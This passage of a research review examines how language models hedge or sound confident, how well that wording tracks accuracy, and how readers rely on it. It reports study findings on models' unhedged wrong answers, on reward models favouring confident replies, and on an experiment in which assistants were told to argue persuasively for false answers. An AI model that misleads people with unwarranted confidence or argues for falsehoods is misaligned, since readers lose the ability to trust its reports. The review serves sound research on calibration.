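The models used to score hedges also vary in how closely they agree with people. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, added hedges to 300 answers and compared a judge model's scores with people's average ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with their own judge and instructions but only 0.21 with the scoring method from 2024, which makes the 2024 results less certain. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found a correlation of 0.88 on short answers with a newer judge.

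### What models write when nobody asks them to hedge

Sadi and colleagues recorded how often five recent open models hedged without being asked to. The models answered 142 quiz and exam questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, since it was 2.2 times as common on wrong answers. The absence of a hedge was much less informative, because 88.9% of right answers and 75.3% of wrong ones had none, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Roughly 56% of all the answers were right, compared with 60% of those without a hedge.

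A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the user meant. The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions. Their error rate on the rest was 52%, compared with 39% on the complete questions, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often (27% for incomplete questions and 22% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

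These figures may understate how much the models hedge in ordinary use, because the system prompt asked for concise answers and the questions didn't come from real conversations. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 83% unhedged.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has figures for each kind of wording, from a system in which a model gives what it remembers separately from what a supplied text contains. These are the results for the remembered part:

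| Wording | Share of answers, Qwen | Accuracy, Qwen | Share of answers, Llama | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 80% | 42% | 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 42% | 20% | 51% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28% | 10% | 30% |
| No marker | 67% | 59% | 29% | 61% |

The markers these models used were informative. But plain statements were right about as often as the average answer (62% for Qwen and 60% for Llama), so they gave the reader almost no information about which answers to trust. Two thirds of Qwen's answers were plain statements.

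### Strong wording in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models express certainty and doubt and how people respond. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 questions from MMLU in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Because models rarely express certainty or doubt unprompted, each prompt included ten sample answers, five that sounded certain and five that sounded unsure. Three raters per language rated GPT-4o's confidence phrases as weak, moderate or strong. The researchers then trained classifiers on those ratings to sort the Llama models' phrases.

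The table compares each model's overall error rate with its error rate when it used strong wording.

| Share of answers that were wrong | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, overall | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, strong wording | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, overall | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong wording | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
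| Llama 3.1 8B, overall | 41% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strong wording | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

GPT-4o's strong wording was some evidence that an answer was right. In English, it raised the odds of a right answer from about 4.3 to 1 to 7.9 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. In Mandarin, 18% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 24% of all its answers. For the Llama models, strong wording made almost no difference, so most of the variation between languages in their rows reflects differences in their overall error rates.

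Rathi and colleagues left out answers without a confidence marker, which removed 71% of GPT-4o's English answers but only 11% of its French ones. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from which answers were kept. The smaller Llama model got only 23% right in German, slightly below chance, which suggests a fault in the German test or its scoring.

GPT-4o broadly followed how speakers of each language usually express confidence. It used strong markers in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones, while 59% of its Japanese answers had weak markers. Some of these differences come from how the raters sorted the phrases. They rated the Japanese for "I think it's X" as weak, but the French and German equivalents as moderate. They also rated German "wahrscheinlich" (probably) as weak and French "probablement" as moderate.

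To study reliance, the researchers recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in each of their two languages. With each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", and not the answer itself. They then chose whether to use the response or look the answer up later.

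Participants relied on strongly worded responses 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure averages all three groups of speakers. The French speakers responded to markers in much the same way in both languages, so the lower French figure doesn't show that French markers are less persuasive. The Japanese speakers relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than in English, including hedges. Hedging is routine in Japanese, so a hedge may be weaker evidence of doubt.

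Rathi and colleagues estimated how often people would rely on a strongly worded answer that was wrong by multiplying how often people relied on such answers by how often the answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. The Japanese figure is 1.57 times the English one, more because the model's error rate was higher (a factor of 1.32) than because readers relied on its answers more (a factor of 1.19). The calculation assumes that people would rely on exam answers as much as they relied on geography answers, and it leaves out how often the model uses strong wording in each language.

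### Whether wording reflects the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues (2024) tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families. Without special instructions, the models wrote no hedges, even when their repeated answers contradicted each other. The researchers averaged faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, so that a model couldn't score well just by being confident most of the time. A model that never hedges scores 0.5, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain improved some of their scores. The highest was 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about mostly obscure subjects.

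However, a model can raise this score without placing its hedges any better. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, whatever the model's confidence $v$. Its score is

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1-|d-v|\bigr)\,dv = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d).$$

If a model gives only plain statements that readers take as certain, its decisiveness $d$ is always 1 and it scores 0.5. If it adds "probably" to every answer and readers take that as 80%, the score rises to 0.66. If readers take every answer as 50% likely to be right, the score is 0.75, higher than any model got in 2024. In all three cases, the wording doesn't help readers tell which answers the model is more confident in. A score above 0.5 is therefore a good sign only if decisiveness also rises and falls with confidence, and Yona and colleagues found little connection between the two.

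*MetaFaith* has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when the models weren't asked to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with whichever request to hedge worked best on each set. A model that made every answer sound 90% certain would get 0.59. Average decisiveness clearly rose with average confidence in only two models, and neither had gone through full post-training.

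The researchers then wrote system prompts that told models to reflect on their confidence before answering. These prompts raised faithfulness scores by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new answers 83% of the time. But in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tried a prompt of this kind on four models and found that the confidence behind different uncertainty markers then differed less. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more hedging overall.

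Training is an alternative to prompting. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's own answers according to how much its repeated answers varied, then trained the model on the hedged answers. They aimed to change the wording of its answers but not the content. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give each sentence a confidence score, then had another model rewrite the response with hedges to match. They report that this preserved accuracy, whereas prompts that ask for reflection had reduced it.

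### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model's hedges could be useful even if they meant something different from a person's, as long as each hedge always meant the same thing. If "perhaps" always went with answers the model repeated 80% of the time, readers could learn to interpret it that way. Liu and Cohan tested whether hedges have stable meanings, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain and measured the average consistency of the sentences in which each hedge appeared.

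Those averages predicted the consistency of new sentences from the same set of questions with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. Markers tended to accompany higher consistency on sets where the model was more accurate, so the same "likely" may deserve more trust on easy questions than on hard ones.

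The order of the markers appears more stable, but largely because the ranking includes plain statements. In Qwen3 32B, the rankings from different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88 with plain statements and 0.27 without them. Most of the other models with a reported comparison also showed large drops. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

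Some assistants also show the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and users may take its tone as a sign of whether the answer is right. Gani and colleagues scored how decisive this text was in several reasoning models. For two of them, the scores were a very poor guide to accuracy on expert and legal questions. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had accuracy ranging from 6% on the expert questions to 76% on the legal ones, but its average decisiveness was almost the same on both, at 0.68 and 0.67. QwQ-32B got 11% of the expert questions and 82% of the legal ones right, with decisiveness of 0.55 and 0.62.

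### One answer written in three ways

Suppose a user asks when and where the pianist Clara Schumann was born and where she died. The assistant would say Leipzig and 1819 every time, but it would name Frankfurt as the place of death in only 60% of its answers and Bonn in the rest. It could word the answer in any of these ways:

- **Plain statement:** "Clara Schumann was born in Leipzig in 1819 and died in Frankfurt."
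- **Blanket disclaimer:** "I can make mistakes, so please check this. Clara Schumann was born in Leipzig in 1819 and died in Frankfurt."
- **Local hedge:** "Clara Schumann was born in Leipzig in 1819. I think she died in Frankfurt, but I'm not sure."

Assume that a reader takes unmarked claims as certain, lowers every claim to 80% after the disclaimer, and reads the local hedge as 60%.

| Version | Birthplace | Birth year | Place of death | Faithfulness |
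|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Blanket disclaimer | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Local hedge | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1.00 |

Only the hedge attached to a single claim shows the reader which claim to check. The general disclaimer is true, but it applies equally to all three claims. If the assistant adds it to every answer, it is just as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1). It may remind a new user that assistants make mistakes, but it can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

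### The cost of hedging everything

When a model hedges constantly, readers either have to check every answer, including the correct ones, or learn to ignore the hedges and miss the ones that matter.

Selective hedging has a similar drawback when a model's uncertainty only weakly predicts its errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined a task in which models placed pieces with a partner's help. The researchers calculated what would happen if a model hedged whenever its stated beliefs were more uncertain than their median level. This rule would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of the correct ones. If 20 of 100 placements were wrong, and the rule flagged 60% of those and 45% of the correct ones, it would produce 48 hedges, 36 of them on correct placements.

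The usual alternative to hedging is to decline to answer when unsure. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. The researchers argue that the model should instead give those answers but hedge the specific detail in doubt, such as a date or a line of code, so that the hedge doesn't get in the user's way.

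If a model can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough to decline the questions it would get wrong, it can't hedge precisely either. But hedging a correct answer unnecessarily does less harm than refusing to give it, because the user still has the answer and can check it.

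## How readers respond to confident answers, and what feedback changes

Well-placed hedges can help and unhedged errors can do harm, but only if they affect what readers believe or do. Researchers measure this by showing people an AI assistant's answers and recording either how likely people think the answers are to be right or whether they follow them.

### What readers take from an explanation

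*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the token probability of its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

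Each model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants read 40 questions with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' default style. These are the results, with ECE for calibration and AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | ECE, model's confidence | ECE, readers' confidence | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
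|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did little better than chance at telling them apart. Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better than those who didn't.

Steyvers and colleagues also conclude that readers consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers picked so that the models' confidence was spread evenly. This meant including many more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a large trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions that participants saw. A reader who expected the usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy by 22 points without misreading any explanations. The AUROC figures are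 better evidence of a problem, because they don't depend on the overall level of readers' confidence.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at spotting errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence. Longer explanations seem to raise readers' confidence much as an assured tone does. If a model writes as much in support of its wrong answers as its right ones, length has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not affect a reader's confidence.

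### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In the second experiment, the researchers also told the models to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. For all three models, readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used the ratings they already had, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

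| Model | Readers' ECE, default | Readers' ECE, matched | Readers' AUROC, default | Readers' AUROC, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUROC between readers and models. With GPT-4o, readers ended up better calibrated than the model, which had been underconfident on the trivia questions.

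These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings they used to measure the gains. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' ECE was 0.20 and their AUROC 0.65, a little over half the improvement seen with the best cut-offs. Each participant also saw a mixture of hedges that matched the assistant's confidence and hedges that didn't, so the experiment didn't test whether people would come to rely on good hedges over time.

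Better judgments of the model's answers didn't lead to better answers from the readers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an option themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different option, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording made no difference to their accuracy. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a better one, and these participants had only their own knowledge and the model's reply. Outside the experiment, readers who doubt an answer could check another source.

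### Plain statements count as certain

Most answers from assistants have no epistemic marker, so it matters a lot how people read a plain statement. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people about obscure capital cities, with help from a fictional assistant called Marvin. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

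The readers relied on strongly worded replies and plain statements almost 90% of the time, and on hedged replies about 10% of the time. Sadi and colleagues scored plain statements as moderately confident, but these readers treated them as highly confident. To such readers, the three quarters of wrong answers that the models Sadi and colleagues tested left unhedged would have sounded certain.

The 90% figure doesn't establish a general rate of reliance, because participants never saw the answers and could judge only by the wording. In the cross-language study, which used a similar task, people relied on strong English wording only 66% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that people disagreed widely about whether to rely on phrases between certainty and doubt.

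The wording of a hedge matters too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) which found that replies beginning "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Impersonal wording, which said there was uncertainty, was less effective. Perhaps readers take the first-person hedge as doubt about the specific answer and the impersonal one as a remark about the subject.

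Readers also seem to like hedges slightly less than other wording, which matters because companies train assistants on readers' preferences. Zhou and colleagues searched four sets of paired replies used to train an open reward model and found hedges in 5.0% of the rejected replies and 4.5% of the preferred ones. Plain replies did slightly better than strongly worded ones. The reward model's scores followed much the same pattern, but with larger differences. When the researchers tested different openings to a reply, plain statements scored 4.0 on average, strong wording 0.8 and hedges −1.9.

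A human preference for unhedged replies may partly explain the bias towards confident replies that Leng and colleagues found in reward models. The difference in the human data is small, though, and some hedged replies may have lost because they were worse answers. If the preference is real, it pushes assistants towards unhedged statements, which readers then take as certain.

### Less reliance or better-placed reliance

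When a hedge makes people follow fewer wrong answers, it may also make them follow fewer right ones. Let $a$ be the share of an assistant's right answers that people accept, and $b$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If half of the answers are right, the share of correct decisions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a disclaimer lowers these to 60% and 40%. They now accept a third fewer errors, but they make the correct decision 60% of the time both before and after. Reliance is better placed only if the difference $a-b$ grows. (Less reliance can still be worth having where accepting a wrong answer costs much more than rejecting a right one.)

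Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati measured both shares in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but easy enough for them to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

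| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47%, and between 41% and 44% in the others. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but it contradicts their claim that explanations increased false trust. These figures don't really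 support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them.

Acceptance of wrong answers rose only with the one-sided argument, by 4 points. Each group had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size, or even the 7-point drop with arguments on both sides. The two-sided version is still the most promising of the five, because readers did as well overall with it as with the full reasoning and accepted fewer wrong answers. That would make it the better choice where errors have serious consequences, but it needs a larger trial.

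Readers were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 57% of the time, although they judged answers slightly better with the full reasoning. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. An explanation that satisfies people may make them less critical, though people may simply have found the reasoning less helpful when it contained visible mistakes.

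### Showing uncertainty more finely

A single percentage for a whole reply doesn't show readers which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether finer detail helps, using eight hard medical questions and 192 people who had degrees but didn't work in medicine. The assistant was wrong on four questions. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, a second saw a percentage for the whole reply, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage for each step, and a fourth saw each word shaded according to its token probability. Participants could open links in the reply and search the web before answering yes or no.

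| Uncertainty shown | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| For the whole reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| For each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| For each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

None of the displays helped people judge when to rely on the assistant. Shading the words made people agree with it more often (73% against 67% with no display), and the increase was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. Agreement differed least between right and wrong answers when people saw a percentage for the whole reply, but participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

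People who saw the diagram of the steps accepted about as many answers as people who saw no uncertainty, but they checked fewer of them. They were less likely to open a link (32% against 56%) or search the web (25% against 34%). They were also less sure of their own final answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the answer without leaving the page. But people who saw it were no more accurate, which suggests that its percentages were not good enough to replace checking. In Sah and colleagues' experiment with human advisers, a confident adviser likewise made people less likely to pay for feedback.

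These results reflect the particular displays used as well as the level of detail. The groups saw different graphics, with uncertainty calculated in different ways, and the researchers deliberately didn't select replies where the uncertainty was informative. A display can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the numbers behind it don't differ between them. Shading individual words can also lead a reader to doubt a sound claim, because a word's token probability is low if the model could have put the same point in several ways.

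Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from Bo and colleagues, who found that several interventions reduced overreliance on a language model's advice without making reliance more appropriate. So a drop in reliance on wrong answers is weak evidence that a hedge or display works, unless the researchers also report whether reliance on right answers changed.

### Learning what the wording is worth

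In all of these experiments, participants judged the answers without learning whether the answers were right. Zhou and colleagues added feedback in a second study. New groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with Marvin, and this time they saw Marvin's full answers. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so relying on all of them would also have scored nothing overall.

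For one group, Marvin used strong wording only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. People in this group at first relied on 94% of the strongly worded answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%. They made the correct decision in 97% of all rounds, on questions few of them could have answered alone.

For a second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strong wording during the first 20 rounds and was perfectly informative after that. These people made the correct decision 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 86% in the last 30, so they didn't fully recover. For a third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. These people decided correctly 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

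Zhou and colleagues describe the second group as overreliant in the early rounds, because people relied on 81% of the strongly worded answers when only 66% were right. But the scoring made this sensible. At 66% accuracy, five wrong answers imply about ten right ones, so relying on all 15 would have earned 5 points, and looking them all up would have earned none. Someone who relied on every strongly worded answer and no hedged one would have made the correct decision in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%, almost exactly what participants achieved. Participants could hardly have used Marvin's wording better, and they lost points because it was misleading.

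The later rounds are better evidence of lasting harm. By then the wording always showed whether an answer was right, yet people still made the wrong decision about one time in seven. Every hedged answer in this group was wrong, but people relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the comparison group. A few confident errors seem to have damaged trust in the wording as a whole.

It isn't clear why people recovered so much better from underconfidence. The scoring may have contributed, since participants lost a point for relying on a wrong answer but only missed gaining one when they passed up a right answer. Zhou and colleagues say their result agrees with an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), who varied the confidence percentages an AI system gave and also found that people had more trouble recovering from overconfidence. Marvin's particular wording is therefore a less likely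 explanation. Still, the groups in Zhou and colleagues' study were small. The researchers also excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so the average user may learn less well than these figures suggest.

### Learning whether the assistant is usually right

Feedback can also teach people how accurate an assistant is, apart from how confident it sounds. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that varied the assistant's accuracy and whether people received feedback, but not the confidence it expressed. Their results therefore concern trust in the assistant's track record.

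Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time (mixed) or never (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who adopted its answer in the fifth conversation.

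| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People followed an assistant with a good record more than one with a bad record only when they received feedback. The apparent preference for the unhelpful assistant among people without feedback in experiment 3 (48% against 38%) could easily be chance. Experiment 3 is the most convincing of the four on the effect of feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive it or not, whereas experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times.

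How much people relied on the assistant depended heavily on what they already believed. In the first two experiments, the last question was one they had been very unsure about, and about 40% would be expected to switch by chance. In experiment 3, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who followed the helpful assistant therefore gave up a correct answer because the assistant had been right four times in a row. They had learned from feedback that it was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong.

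Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust an AI assistant from the start and that experience mostly reduces that trust. Experiment 4 provides good evidence for the high initial trust. In first conversations where people disagreed with their adviser, they adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human persuader's 50% of the time. But experiment 3 suggests that feedback can also increase trust, because people followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time with feedback and only 38% without. A helpful record, compared with a mixed one, also raised trust in the model more than trust in people. In the last conversation of experiment 4, 90% followed a model with a helpful record and 55% followed one with a mixed record, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisers.

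People who got no feedback could still notice some errors. When the assistant disagreed with them in the early conversations of experiment 3, which were about questions they had felt sure of, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. In experiment 2, people without feedback rated the helpful assistant as wrong less often than they did the unhelpful one, but they followed both equally in the last conversation. They seem to have resisted some individual false claims without becoming more wary of the assistant.

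How much more persuasive the assistant was when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood depended largely on people's prior knowledge. Across the experiments, the gap was close to zero when people had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points when they had been 90% confident. This fits Thomas and McFadyen's account of the confidence heuristic, in which listeners rely most on a speaker's manner when they know least.

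Unlike ordinary assistants, the ones in these experiments were also instructed to defend falsehoods. Some users will notice when an ordinary assistant changes its answer under questioning. The experiments may therefore overstate how often assistants persuade people in everyday use, although this wouldn't explain why the assistant's track record mattered only when there was feedback.

### How much feedback a realistic assistant would take

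People in these studies could learn unusually easily how reliable the assistants were. For the first group, Marvin's wording always showed whether its answer was right, and Jones and colleagues' unhelpful assistant was wrong four times in a row. Real assistants are wrong some of the time, both when they sound confident and when they hedge.

Suppose a reader thinks an assistant's confident answers are right either 90% or 75% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by $0.75/0.90$, or about 0.83. Each wrong answer multiplies them by $0.25/0.10$, which is 2.5. If the true figure is 75%, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

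$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.90} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} \approx 0.092$$

for each answer the reader checks. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the reader has to check about $\ln 20/0.092$, or 32, confident answers. Somebody who finds out the truth about one confident answer in ten would need more than 300 of them. By contrast, four errors in a row bring the odds to about 39 to 1 straight away.

This is also the best case, because it assumes the reader remembers every outcome and calculates correctly. Stanciu and Fiser's participants, on average, failed to correct for a player's overconfidence even after 120 guesses. If an assistant's accuracy also varies by subject, a reader needs a separate record for each subject. Quick learning in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that users will discover moderate overconfidence on their own.

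### Whether laboratory questions exaggerate the problem

A fair objection is that people in these studies rely on the assistant because they have nothing else to rely on. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and Steyvers and colleagues told theirs not to look up the trivia answers. Most of the studies used questions chosen to be hard, and mistakes had little or no consequence. Outside a study, a person with a real tax bill could check the government's website.

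The objection applies to some of the numbers. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, a much higher error rate than most users meet on everyday questions. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so 42% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have accepted 67.5 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones out of every 100. About 7% of their accepted answers would then have been wrong, though a user could still accept many wrong answers over a year.

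Being able to check an answer may not be enough for people to catch its errors. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, participants had a search panel next to the answer and links inside it, but those who saw no uncertainty measure still accepted 52% of the wrong answers. They reported using web search for 57% of the questions the assistant got wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that search engines don't readily answer, so checking would help more with easy factual questions, but users often won't know which kind they are asking. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of the questions right.

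People also don't always check answers when they can. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In their own survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about two thirds of the users said they had come across invented or false answers. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% said it hadn't changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of the large drops happened during the survey, after people saw its example of a false answer. This suggests users may keep trusting an assistant partly because they haven't been shown an error.

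Surveys like this rely on self-reports and can't show whether the people who kept their trust were right to do so. Only 11% of respondents said they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One trusted the answers completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70% to 80% when it would. Higher stakes are a sensible reason to check answers more often, but they don't change how likely an answer is to be right.

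## How the match has changed across model generations

Newer models mostly have lower calibration errors than older ones, but the error can fall without making confidence a better guide to any particular answer. What a user learns about one model's confidence percentages also may not hold for the next. It takes about 30 checked confident answers to notice moderate overconfidence, and companies replace their assistants every few months, often before a user could have checked that many.

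### Three kinds of improvement

Suppose an assistant answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and states 90% confidence every time. Its successor could answer 70 correctly and still state 90% every time. It could instead answer 40 correctly again but state 60% every time. Or it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better, stating 100% for 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 80% for the other 50, of which 5 are right.

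The table compares the four assistants by calibration error, in percentage points. It uses the root-mean-square (RMS) version because the longest series of published results does.

| Assistant | Accuracy | Mean confidence | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 90% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Right more often | 70% | 90% | 20 | 0.5 |
| Lower confidence | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.5 |
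| Better separation | 40% | 90% | 54 | 0.81 |

Only the assistant with better separation gives percentages that help a user decide which answers to trust. Its answers are right 70% of the time when it states 100%, and 10% of the time when it states 80%. Yet it has the highest calibration error of the four, because its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 and 70 points, which have a root mean square of 54. The assistant that is right more often is still a better assistant, but its stated confidence of 90% does not help a user find the 30 wrong answers.

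### Humanity's Last Exam

The longest series of calibration results comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected the questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and other questions cover topics such as the syllables of Biblical Hebrew and the number of tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Each model tested gives an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and OpenAI's o3-mini model checks the answer against the official one.

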